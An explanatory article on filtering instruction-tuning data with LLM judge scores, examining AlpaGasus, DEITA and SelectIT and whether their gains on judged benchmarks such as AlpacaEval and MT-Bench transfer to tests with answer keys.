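# Selecting instruction-tuning data with LLM judge scores, and whether it raises leaderboard results

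## Background: instruction data, LLM judges and the benchmarks that use them

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is the further training of a pretrained language model on instructions paired with the responses it should give. Before this step, the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Instruction datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, and many of the pairs are bad. Since 2023, many developers have therefore had a second language model rate the pairs and have trained only on those with high ratings. Models trained this way often score better on benchmarks graded by another language model, but it is less clear whether they are better in a wider sense.

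### Instruction pairs and their errors

A pair might have the instruction "Name the capital of Tanzania" and the response "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." During training, the model assigns a probability to each successive word of the response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise those probabilities. It would do the same for the false response "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." The quality of the pairs matters because the training procedure doesn't check whether responses are true.

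Many of the early selection experiments used the same pool (the full set of pairs from which a subset is selected), almost all of it written by a language model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 pairs of instructions and responses written by people. They gave these as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated about 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the whole pool took three hours on eight graphics processors. Five of the student authors then compared the new model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model wrote which, and the new model won 90 comparisons to 89.

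Taori and colleagues don't describe any step for checking the responses. text-davinci-003 wrote fluently even when it was wrong, and its mistakes went into the pool. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of the 52,002 pairs had incorrect or irrelevant responses. Volunteers had already begun to clean the pool by hand, which is slow. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that using a stronger model to write the responses would help only partly, because its wrong answers are more eloquent and harder to spot.

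The Alpaca model named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, an error that could have come from the pool or from LLaMA's pretraining. The pool's influence on style is easier to see, because Alpaca's answers tended to be shorter than ChatGPT's, as text-davinci-003's were.

### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares responses. Usually, a program inserts the instruction and response into a prompt template, then extracts a number or letter from the judge's output. Some judges are also trained specifically for the task.

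A pointwise score rates one response on its own. *AlpaGasus* has the judge score a named quality, such as accuracy, from 0 to 5 and then explain the score. For the question about Tanzania, a competent judge should give "Dodoma" about a 5 and "Dar es Salaam" about a 1. Other prompts combine many qualities into one score. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on defending models against malicious fine-tuning, has the judge weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a single rating from 1 to 10. Including depth and detail in the criteria comes close to asking for long answers.

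In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two responses to the same instruction is better. The documentation for the AlpacaEval benchmark, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, includes a real example in which two versions of GPT-4 explained how US states got their names. The judge picked the answer with bold headings and a wider range of examples, and described the other as accurate but less comprehensive. Its explanation did not mention that the answers gave different meanings for "Alabama" ("thicket clearers" in one and "plant gatherers" in the other).

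Pointwise scores suit data selection because most pools hold only one response per instruction, and scoring each instruction-response pair takes a single call to the judge. Benchmarks can use comparisons because they also have a response from a reference model. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so AlpacaEval's software shuffles the order. Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when their model won twice, or won once and drew once.

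A single verdict from an LLM judge is weak evidence, so benchmarks depend on averaging hundreds of them. In AlpacaEval's own validation, the original GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 69.2% of cases. A single crowd-worker did so in 65.7%, which isn't a demanding standard. Agreement seems lower when judges compare recent strong models, whose answers are closer in quality. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested ten judge set-ups against human votes and found values of Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they re-annotated 200 comparisons themselves, they reached only 0.2.

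### AlpacaEval and its two versions

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, each needing a single reply. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, list five older test sets as their origin: Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Vicuna and Koala. The model under test answers every prompt, and the judge compares each answer with a stored answer from a fixed reference model. The win rate is the average verdict:

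win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

Here pᵢ is 1 if the judge prefers the tested model's answer to prompt i, 0 if it prefers the reference answer, and ½ for a tie. A model whose answers match the reference exactly gets 50%.

In version 1, from 2023, text-davinci-003 supplied the reference answers and GPT-4 was the judge. Version 2.0, from January 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) for both. The judge now outputs a single token naming the winner, and the software uses that token's probability, so pᵢ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In March 2024 the developers changed the default metric to a length-controlled win rate, which is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

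Changing the reference model changed every score. The version 1 figures below come from AlpacaEval's documentation. The raw version 2.0 figures date from July 2024 and are preserved in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu.

| Model | Version 1 win rate (%) | Version 2.0 raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3 | 23.6 |
| Claude (first version) | 88.4 | 17.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4 | 5.8 |
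| text-davinci-001 | 15.2 | 2.8 |

Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, beat text-davinci-003 in 70% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 1 but beat GPT-4 Turbo in only about 6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A model reported at 75% on version 1 may therefore be very similar to one reported at 3% on version 2.0. The stronger opponent probably explains most of the drop, though the judge also changed between versions and may explain some of it.

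Scores near the bottom of AlpacaEval 2.0 are also very close together. The gap between Vicuna-13B and text-davinci-001 shrank from 55 points to 3 in this version. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied this effect on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, using 22 different reference models. When the reference was OpenAI's o3, it beat every rival on roughly 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the rivals. Mid-ranked reference models produced better rankings, and the same was true on AlpacaEval. The closeness of low scores matters for data selection because the first experiments trained small models. A two-point gain on version 2.0 is equivalent to winning about sixteen more prompts.

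### Benchmarks with and without a judge

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and a judge, originally GPT-4, rates each answer from 1 to 10. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that ten recent models averaged 9.58 under a Gemini judge, which leaves almost no room to show improvement.

Arena-Hard takes 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. An LLM judge first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 and gives a verdict on a five-step scale. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts and uses reference answers from newer models. LMSYS (2024), which built the benchmark, calculated that the original version could distinguish 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models with 95% confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench.

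IFEval doesn't need an LLM judge because a short program can check the requirements in its prompts, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Multiple-choice tests don't need one either. The best known is MMLU, a large set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses MMLU's answer key as an objective check on judges. Scores on these tests don't depend on a judge's preferences, but the tests measure only narrow skills. A model can meet a word limit or pick the right letter and still write answers that people dislike.

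Small differences on the judged benchmarks may not be meaningful, even when the method is sound. Ayyagari ran the same Gemini judge ten times on identical answers at temperature zero, and 5.3% of AlpacaEval 2.0 verdicts still flipped between runs. Most of that noise averaged out, and the top of the ranking did not change. But the number of prompts is small, and four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were within statistical error.

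### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval's leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, and Klu called it stale in October 2026. Its highest length-controlled score, 86.46%, belongs to NullModel, which its makers built to show how easy the benchmark is to game. The maintainers updated the software more recently, adding an option to judge with GPT-4.1 in August 2025. A year later, OpenTrain AI checked the code for *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page that tracks research code, and found no changes after 9 August 2025.

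The default judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available through OpenAI's API. A comment in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026, although OpenAI's list gave 23 October; both dates have passed. The stored reference answers survive, but researchers can't score a new model exactly as the published leaderboard did.

Researchers still use the prompts. Ayyagari chose AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard in September 2026 because they are so prevalent in work on post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports the official win rates. *PLC-DPO* (2026) covers both versions but uses only the first 200 prompts, to save money. *SLDR* uses 104 prompts and replaces the comparison with GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 10, so its "AlpacaEval" result isn't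 a win rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps the length-controlled win rate but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, for reliability and to cut costs by about 90%. The Olmo team wrote, half-jokingly, that they are "incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it."

AlpacaEval's reference answers, which come from GPT-4 Turbo, are also dated. Using an open Gemma model as judge, Lushtaku and colleagues measured a 78% win rate against them for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. An AlpacaEval score from 2026 therefore means little unless the judge, number of prompts and AlpacaEval version are known, and comparisons are safest between models within one paper.

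### Two jobs for a judge, and the meaning of transfer

An experiment can use an LLM judge at two points. The selection judge scores the pairs in the pool, and those scores determine which pairs the model trains on. The evaluation judge scores the trained model's answers on a benchmark. The two judges may be different models, related models or the same model.

*Olmo 3* has an example of the last case, in a later training stage that uses a better and a worse response to each prompt. For part of that data, GPT-4.1 rated four responses per prompt, and the team kept the best and the worst. GPT-4.1 was also the judge for AlpacaEval. In one development run, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 29.8 before this stage to 45.4 after it, while MMLU rose from 66.3 to 68.1 and IFEval fell from 82.1 to 79.3. These figures reflect the whole stage, so they can't show how much GPT-4.1's ratings contributed.

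The central question about judge-based selection is whether it produces transfer, meaning an improvement on a benchmark that the selection judge did not score. A higher win rate from a second judge counts as transfer, but it is a weaker test because the two judges may favor the same kind of answer, particularly if they are related models. IFEval and MMLU rule this out because they don't use an LLM judge. However, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence against a filter, because a model acquires most of the knowledge that MMLU tests during pretraining.

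Because the definition includes the word "caused", a model trained on filtered data also needs to be compared with a random baseline, which is a model trained in the same way on the same number of pairs, drawn at random from the same pool. Beating a model trained on the full pool doesn't show that the judge chose well, because filtering changes both which pairs a model sees and how many.

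## Filtering by a score threshold: the AlpaGasus experiment

The simplest judge-based filter scores every pair and keeps those that reach a fixed threshold. Chen and colleagues tested it on the Alpaca pool in 2023 and named the resulting model AlpaGasus. They discarded more than four-fifths of the pool, and GPT-4 still preferred the new model's answers to those of a model trained on the whole pool. The base models, LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), are long obsolete. The experiment is still worth studying because it had a random baseline, which many comparisons of this kind lack, and because both people and GPT-4 compared the answers.

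### The rating prompt and the threshold

Each item in the Alpaca pool has an instruction, a response and sometimes an input, such as a sentence to complete. For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT rate every response for accuracy on the 0-to-5 scale. The prompt asked for the score before the explanation. Because a language model writes its output in order, the explanation could not affect the score.

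The filter then applied one rule:

S = {x ∈ V : G(x, p) ≥ τ}

Here V is the pool, x is one pair (with its input, if any), p is the rating prompt, and G(x, p) is the score ChatGPT gives x. The threshold is τ, and S is the set of pairs the filter keeps.

One of the 52,002 instructions was "Compare and contrast commercial banks and investment banks." The response explained that commercial banks take deposits and make loans, while investment banks trade securities and serve companies and governments. ChatGPT gave it a score of 4.0, with the explanation that it was mostly accurate but needed more specific examples and more about regulation. The threshold was 4.5, so the filter discarded the pair. A list of 17 non-alcoholic drinks scored 4.5 and was kept, although ChatGPT flagged that milkshakes appeared twice.

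Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 after looking at a histogram of the scores. It kept 9,229 pairs, about 18% of the pool. ChatGPT scored in half-point steps, so the next threshold down was 4.0, which would have kept about 39,000 pairs, or 75%. About 30,000 pairs must therefore have scored exactly 4.0, and because the scores didn't distinguish between them, no threshold could have kept half the pool.

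Chen and colleagues used the same training settings as the original Alpaca model. The 7B model went through the selected data three times, which took 14 minutes on four graphics processors instead of 80 minutes. They estimated that this cut the cost from $27.31 to $4.78 for the 7B model, and from $225.28 to $40.96 for the 13B model. These estimates cover only the hardware for training, not the 52,002 ratings. Because the number of passes was fixed, the smaller dataset also produced fewer updates to the model's weights, about 216 at 7B compared with about 1,219 for the full pool. The random baseline had the same number of updates as AlpaGasus, so a comparison between those two isn't affected by this difference.

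### Comparisons judged by GPT-4

The 730 test prompts came from four sets: Self-Instruct (252), WizardLM (218), Koala (180) and Vicuna (80). All but WizardLM also supply prompts to AlpacaEval. GPT-4 saw two models' answers to the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A win in one order and a loss in the other counted as a tie. Chen and colleagues summarized the verdicts as a winning score:

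winning score = (wins − losses) / number of prompts + 1

A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses, and 2 means the model won on every prompt. For example, 40 wins, 11 ties and 29 losses on the 80 Vicuna prompts give a score of 1.14.

On all four prompt sets, at both 7B and 13B, AlpaGasus beat the model trained on the full pool. It also beat the random baseline, which had the same number of training pairs and updates, so ChatGPT's choice of pairs probably explains that difference.

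Chen and colleagues then varied the amount of data. The 7B model trained with the looser threshold of 4.0 beat the full-pool model on Koala and WizardLM but had no advantage on Vicuna or Self-Instruct, and did worse than AlpaGasus. They also trained models on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 selected pairs. About 6,000 pairs were enough to match the full pool, but the model trained on all 9,229 did best on every prompt set.

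These results are hard to explain if the filter works by removing errors. The 4.0 threshold removed about 13,000 pairs, including the blank and plainly wrong responses that Chen and colleagues show in their appendix, but it helped on only two prompt sets. Most of the gain came from also removing the roughly 30,000 pairs that scored 4.0, and the published examples of those are mostly accurate. Cutting the selected pairs to 3,000 or 6,000 made the model worse, so a smaller dataset was not an advantage in itself. ChatGPT's highest scores seem to reflect something besides correctness, perhaps fuller answers.

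### Other pools and base models

In the appendices, Chen and colleagues repeat the experiment with other models and data. One version uses LLaMA-2, a newer base model. Another uses Dolly, a pool of about 15,000 pairs that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand. A further version keeps the Alpaca instructions but replaces the responses with GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues chart the verdicts for each prompt set, and the table gives the totals for all 730 prompts. Each row compares the opponent named in the second column with a model trained on pairs that scored at least 4.5.

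| Pool and base model | Opponent's training data | Wins | Ties | Losses | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, LLaMA-2 7B | 9,000 random pairs | 296 | 206 | 228 | 1.09 |
| Alpaca, LLaMA-2 7B | Full pool (52,000) | 296 | 214 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Dolly, LLaMA 13B | 3,000 random pairs | 311 | 179 | 240 | 1.10 |
| Dolly, LLaMA 13B | Full pool (15,000) | 309 | 184 | 237 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 responses, LLaMA 7B | 13,000 random pairs | 286 | 226 | 218 | 1.09 |
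| GPT-4 responses, LLaMA 7B | Full pool (52,000) | 255 | 224 | 251 | 1.01 |

In every row but the last, the filtered model won on roughly 40% of prompts and lost on roughly 30%. A gap that large over 730 prompts would rarely occur by chance, but the advantage is modest. A user comparing one answer from each model would often prefer the unfiltered one or see no difference.

On the Alpaca and Dolly pools, the filtered model beat the random baseline and the full-pool model by almost the same margin. This suggests that a random fifth of the data was about as good as all of it, at least as judged by GPT-4, and that good selection improved on both. On the pool of GPT-4 responses, the filtered model again beat the random baseline but only tied with the full-pool model, so discarding three-quarters of the pairs seems to have hurt about as much as choosing well helped. Filtering may help less when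 the original responses are better, though it still reduces the cost of training.

Chen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to rate helpfulness instead of accuracy. About 42,000 pairs then scored exactly 4.0, and only about 2,000 reached 4.5. A model trained on those 2,000 beat the full-pool model on three of the four prompt sets, despite using only 4% of the data. But against a model trained on 2,000 random pairs, it had 291 wins and 265 losses, a gap that could easily be chance. It may have beaten the full-pool model mostly because LLaMA needed little data, not because of the ratings.

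### The human study

Three people compared answers from the two 13B models, AlpaGasus and the model trained on the full pool. They judged answers to 160 prompts, 40 from each set, on relevance, completeness, coherence and accuracy, and could say that neither answer was significantly better. AlpaGasus won on 63 prompts, lost on 33 and tied on 64.

A sign test can check whether that margin exceeds chance. It ignores the ties and treats each of the other 96 prompts as a coin toss. If the raters had no real preference, AlpaGasus would win about 48 of them, with a standard deviation of √96 / 2, or about 4.9. It won 63, which is about three standard deviations more. A gap that large, in either direction, would happen by chance about three times in 1,000. AlpaGasus's true share of wins, excluding ties, is probably between 56% and 74%.

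So the preference was real for these two models and these three raters, though three is very few. The test also doesn't measure how much the result would change if Chen and colleagues retrained both models with the data in a different order.

The reported counts are inconsistent. An appendix chart that breaks the study down by prompt set gives totals of 79 wins, 44 ties and 37 losses. That margin would also exceed chance, so the conclusion holds with either set of counts. According to the chart, the preference was strongest on Self-Instruct (25 wins and 5 losses) and absent on Vicuna (17 of each).

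The raters' verdicts support the claim that the filtered data was better than the full pool. But the raters did not compare AlpaGasus with the random baseline, so their verdicts don't show that people would notice the benefit of ChatGPT's choices over random ones.

### Tests with answer keys

Chen and colleagues also ran four tests that need no LLM judge. Besides MMLU, they used BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; DROP, a reading comprehension test that often requires arithmetic; and HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python programs that are then run to see whether they work.

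With the Alpaca pool, AlpaGasus beat the random baseline on all four benchmarks, but on MMLU it scored below the model trained on the full pool, with 38.78 against 40.86 at 7B. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the gap is about 290 questions, too many to attribute to the choice of questions. Filtering therefore lowered the score on academic knowledge, even though GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers.

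The results for the Dolly pool, in percent, have a similar pattern:

| Test | 7B, selected 3,000 | 7B, random 3,000 | 7B, full pool | 13B, selected 3,000 | 13B, random 3,000 | 13B, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.83 | 35.01 | 36.25 | 46.92 | 44.39 | 46.13 |
| BBH | 31.76 | 31.33 | 30.73 | 36.37 | 36.15 | 35.80 |
| DROP | 22.45 | 20.73 | 22.33 | 34.24 | 31.61 | 26.94 |
| HumanEval | 9.78 | 9.76 | 7.93 | 14.92 | 10.98 | 14.63 |

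Models trained on the selected data scored higher than those trained on random data in all eight comparisons, but several of the differences are tiny. The 7B models differ by 0.02 points on HumanEval, where each of the 164 problems counts for 0.6 points. Both gaps on BBH are below half a point. Averaged over the four tests, selection raised scores over random data by about 0.7 points at 7B and 2.3 at 13B.

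The larger gaps at 13B look more convincing, but the DROP scores are a reason for caution. The model trained on the full pool scored 4.7 points lower on DROP than the one trained on 3,000 random pairs. Neither dataset was selected by a judge, so DROP scores evidently moved by several points for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's ratings. That difference is larger than the 2.6-point gain from selection on the same test. The table gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

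The wins in all eight comparisons are still some evidence of transfer. They are weaker evidence than eight independent wins would be, because four of the comparisons involve one pair of models and four involve another.

### What the filter discarded

The examples in the appendices show that ChatGPT gave low scores to plainly bad responses. One instruction asked for a company logo, and the response was only a placeholder for missing output. Another asked whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, and the response began "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave both responses a score of 2.0.

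The discarded examples that scored 4.0 are harder to fault. In the Dolly pool, one instruction asked "What is a bicameral legislature?" and the response was "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." ChatGPT called this accurate and concise, then gave it 4.0 because it lacked additional information or examples. Another instruction asked for at least seven crops grown in California. The response listed seven, and ChatGPT gave it 4.0 because California grows many others.

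ChatGPT was supposed to rate accuracy, but in these cases it took off points for missing detail. Short responses seem to have been at risk only when a longer response was possible. "George Washington" got 5.0 as the answer to a question about the first US president. ChatGPT also missed some mistakes. It gave 5.0 to "Keeps doctor away" as the end of the proverb about an apple a day and called it perfect, although "the" is missing.

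The filter also removed a disproportionate share of the code examples. Chen and colleagues searched the Alpaca pool for the names of four programming languages (Python, Java, C++ and C#) and found 718 pairs. The filter kept 85 of them, or 12%, compared with 18% of the whole pool. A random filter that kept the same share of the pool would have kept about 127, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The search was crude, since it would miss code in other languages and any program whose language the text didn't name.

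Chen and colleagues link this loss to weaker coding. At 7B, AlpaGasus matched or beat the full-pool model on 22 of the 29 skills in the WizardLM set but did worse on the other seven, including code generation. They conclude that a filter should keep the categories balanced.

The evidence for that link is weak. On WizardLM's 18 code-generation prompts, the 7B model won 3, tied 5 and lost 10, while the 13B model, trained on the same selected pairs, won 7, tied 8 and lost 3. If the missing examples had damaged coding ability, the damage should probably have appeared at both sizes. The advice about balance is still sensible, because a score threshold doesn't account for how many examples remain in each category. A pool with more code than Alpaca's 1.4% would be a better test of whether filtering harms coding ability.

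### Judges from the same company

ChatGPT selected the data and GPT-4 was the main evaluation judge. OpenAI made both models, and they may have given higher scores to the same tone, layout or level of detail. If so, the filtered data would have trained LLaMA to write in a style that GPT-4 scores highly, whether or not the answers were more useful.

The random baseline addresses only part of this concern. It makes dataset size and the number of updates poor explanations for AlpaGasus's advantage, but a model that had learned the style GPT-4 scores highly would also beat the baseline. The human study is more helpful because raters who were not OpenAI models also preferred AlpaGasus.

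Chen and colleagues also used Claude-2, made by Anthropic, as the selection judge. It gave whole-number scores, and they kept about 8,000 pairs. With GPT-4 as the evaluation judge, the resulting 7B model had roughly 320 wins and 230 losses against a model trained on randomly selected data. Its lead over the model trained on the full pool was narrower, at roughly 280 to 244, and it was behind on one of the four prompt sets. So the gain over random data did not depend on OpenAI supplying both judges. Claude-2 and GPT-4 could still share a bias, perhaps toward detailed answers.

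Chen and colleagues tried a second evaluation prompt, which told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdict, and AlpaGasus stayed ahead on all four prompt sets. But GPT-4 may not have followed that instruction, so measuring the lengths of the answers is a better check. Other researchers later did this when they tested AlpaGasus-selected data on AlpacaEval 2.0.

For the Alpaca pool and these small models, the experiment is good evidence that selecting training data by ChatGPT's ratings works better than selecting it at random. It is less clear that the selected data did more than make the models' answers more appealing to judges. The human study had no random baseline, and on the tests where Chen and colleagues had both a random baseline and an answer key, most gains were small.

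## Trained scorers, self-ratings, reward models and diversity rules

ChatGPT gave about 30,000 Alpaca pairs the same score, so AlpaGasus could not rank them against one another. The method also needed a call to a commercial model for every pair, and because it rated each pair on its own, it could keep any number of near-copies. Later methods replace the prompted rating with a finer or cheaper score, and several add a rule that makes the selected pairs differ from one another. Their published gains usually come from several steps combined, so it is hard to tell how much the judge's scores contributed.

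### DEITA: a scorer trained on ranked rewrites

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, noticed that ChatGPT gives almost every example a high score when it scores them one at a time. For their method, DEITA, they took 2,000 pairs from the Alpaca pool and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times to make it harder, for example by adding constraints or requiring more steps of reasoning. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together in one prompt. For the instruction "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" and three harder versions of it, ChatGPT gave scores of 8, 8, 7 and 8 when it rated them separately, and 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it rated them together.

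Liu and colleagues trained a LLaMA 7B model on these scores to predict complexity from the instruction alone. They trained a second scorer for quality in the same way, after ChatGPT had rewritten each response to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. The two small models could then score a pool of 300,000 pairs without further calls to ChatGPT. Developers still use this approach. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, describes small classifiers trained on an LLM judge's ratings to filter text at large scale.

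DEITA's published examples suggest that its quality scorer partly learned to reward length. For an instruction to name a book about a political movement, a one-sentence response that gave a title scored 2, while versions padded with general praise scored 3, 4 and 5. For an instruction to write three new lines of a poem, the highest-scoring version had nine. DEITA also adds up the scores of all the turns in a conversation, which gives long conversations an advantage.

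### Near-duplicates and the similarity rule

A score describes one instruction-response pair, but a pair's value for training depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose a pool has 200 requests for a vegetarian meal plan, all with similar, good responses. They will get similar scores, so a threshold will tend to keep all of them or none. If it keeps them all, the model probably learns little new after the first few, and the rest take places that other kinds of instruction could have had. Sorting by quality alone can therefore fill a dataset with near-duplicates, especially when only a small share of the pool is kept and one large group ranks at the top.

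DEITA multiplies each pair's complexity score c by its quality score q and sorts the pool by the product, highest first. It then goes down the list and compares each pair with those it has already chosen. For this comparison, LLaMA 13B converts each pair into a vector, and the program computes the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. DEITA adds the pair only if its highest similarity to any chosen pair is below 0.9, and it stops when the dataset reaches the planned size. (Liu and colleagues call this number a distance, but the rule only makes sense for a similarity.)

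The table shows the procedure with invented scores for five pairs, when the aim is to keep three.

| Instruction | c | q | c × q | Highest similarity to a chosen pair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week of cheap vegetarian dinners | 5 | 5 | 25 | none chosen yet | Kept |
| Plan a week of cheap vegan dinners | 5 | 4.8 | 24 | 0.96 | Skipped |
| Fix a Python function that sorts dates | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.55 | Kept |
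| Explain why the Moon has phases | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.60 | Kept |
| Name the capital of Tanzania | 1 | 5 | 5 | not computed | Not reached |

Sorting by the product alone would have kept both dinner plans and dropped the question about the Moon. The answer about Tanzania is as good as any of the others, but that example ranks last because its complexity score is low. DEITA is therefore likely to discard most short factual questions, however good the answers are.

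Liu and colleagues also tested each part separately, training LLaMA 13B on 6,000 pairs each time. Random pairs gave an MT-Bench score of 5.84, compared with 6.27 for pairs selected by complexity alone and 6.19 for pairs selected by quality alone. To test the similarity rule, they kept the average scores of the selected pairs close to the pool's average. The rule raised MT-Bench from 5.82 to 6.17, so variety helped about as much as selecting by quality.

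### DEITA's results

The next table compares full DEITA selection with random pairs from the same pool. The AlpacaEval figures are version 1 win rates, and all the base models are now obsolete.

| Base model | Pairs | MT-Bench, DEITA | MT-Bench, random | AlpacaEval, DEITA (%) | AlpacaEval, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 13B | 6,000 | 6.46 | 5.84 | 77.08 | 73.91 |
| LLaMA-1 13B | 10,000 | 6.60 | 6.03 | 78.01 | 71.52 |
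| LLaMA-2 13B | 10,000 | 6.79 | 5.78 | 81.09 | 65.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 10,000 | 7.32 | 5.89 | 81.67 | 56.90 |

DEITA beat random selection in every comparison. In the first row, the AlpacaEval gain is about 26 prompts out of 805, or roughly one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. The gains in the last two rows are far too large to be chance, but they grow mainly because the random baseline gets worse. Between LLaMA-1 and Mistral with 10,000 pairs, DEITA's win rate rises by 4 points while the random baseline's falls by 15. It is odd that Mistral 7B, the stronger base model, did so much worse than LLaMA-1 13B with random data, and those baselines may have been unusually weak.

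Liu and colleagues remark that the gains on AlpacaEval don't match those on MT-Bench. For example, their LLaMA-1 model trained on 10,000 pairs beat Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench (6.60 to 6.39) but had a lower AlpacaEval win rate (78.01% to 82.11%). They attribute the mismatch to AlpacaEval testing less coding, mathematics and reasoning, the areas where their Mistral models did well.

Liu and colleagues also compared DEITA's trained quality scorer with direct ratings from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was too expensive to run on the whole pool, so they had it rate 50,000 pairs for accuracy, as in AlpaGasus. A model trained on the 6,000 highest-rated pairs scored 5.61 on MT-Bench. When DEITA's scorer chose from the same 50,000 pairs, the result was 5.85, which is better than with ChatGPT's ratings but no better than with random selection. The result reached 6.19 only when the scorer could choose from all 300,000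 pairs. On a weaker pool of 100,000 pairs, choosing the longest responses worked almost as well as using the quality scorer (5.65 against 5.67).

Four researchers also compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred the DEITA model to the random baseline on 34 prompts, preferred the baseline on 23 and had no clear preference on 43. If the ties are left out, chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in five.

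On four tests with answer keys, including MMLU, DEITA's average was higher than the random baseline's for all three base models, but the individual scores are less convincing. MMLU rose from 47.4 to 60.6 with LLaMA-1 but by only 0.1 with LLaMA-2, so the LLaMA-1 gain looks anomalous. LLaMA-2's average rose 1.4 points because of a 10-point gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its scores fell on two of the other three tests.

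### SelectIT: scores from the model's own probabilities

A judge that outputs a 4 may have given that token a probability of 95% or 40%, and the rating alone doesn't show which. *SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to rank pairs. The judges were base models from LLaMA-2, the same family that was then trained on the selected data, so the method needed no commercial model or specially trained scorer.

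A prompt asks for a rating from 1 to K, with K set to 5. The program reads the probability P of each rating token and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

pₖ = Pₖ / (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K)

The most probable rating is S_base, and its rescaled probability is p_max. The token-level score multiplies S_base by the average gap between p_max and the probabilities of the other ratings:

S_token = S_base × (|p₁ − p_max| + … + |p_K − p_max|) / (K − 1)

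Since p_max is the largest of the probabilities and they add up to 1, this simplifies to:

S_token = S_base × (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

A rating of 4 therefore gives a score of 3.75 when its probability is 0.95 and 2.5 when its probability is 0.70. Oddly, the formula can give a pair a low score because the model is split between two neighboring high ratings. If 4 and 5 each have a probability of 0.5, the score is at most 1.9, which ranks the pair below one that the model rates 2 with certainty, which scores 2.0.

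The wording of a prompt also affects ratings, so SelectIT repeats this step with K differently worded prompts and penalizes disagreement between them:

S_sent = mean(S_token) / (1 + α × standard deviation(S_token))

With α set to 0.2, a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.42 give about 2.77. Finally, SelectIT averages the scores from several models, weighting each by its number of parameters θ:

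S_model = Σᵢ (θᵢ / Σⱼ θⱼ) × S_sent,ᵢ

Liu and colleagues used the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. Weighting their ratings by parameter count gives them weights of 8%, 14% and 78%, so a 7B model is trained on data selected mostly using the ratings of a model ten times its size.

SelectIT kept the top 20%, or about 10,400 pairs, of a version of the Alpaca pool with responses by GPT-4. It used no separate diversity rule. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks: AlpacaEval, MMLU, BBH, HumanEval, school mathematics problems and a reading test in 11 languages.

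| Training data | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 34.1 | 44.2 |
| Random 20% | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| Longest 20% | 35.5 | 47.1 |
| SelectIT's top 20% | 36.2 | 47.1 |

SelectIT beat random selection by about 2 points at both 7B and 13B. But keeping the longest examples worked as well at 13B and gave two-thirds of the gain at 7B. SelectIT tended to choose longer examples and more calculation problems, so its scores may correlate strongly with length. On AlpacaEval alone, the 7B model trained on SelectIT's choices scored 35.7%, compared with 34.2% when trained on the full pool and 35.4% when trained on pairs selected by ChatGPT's ratings.

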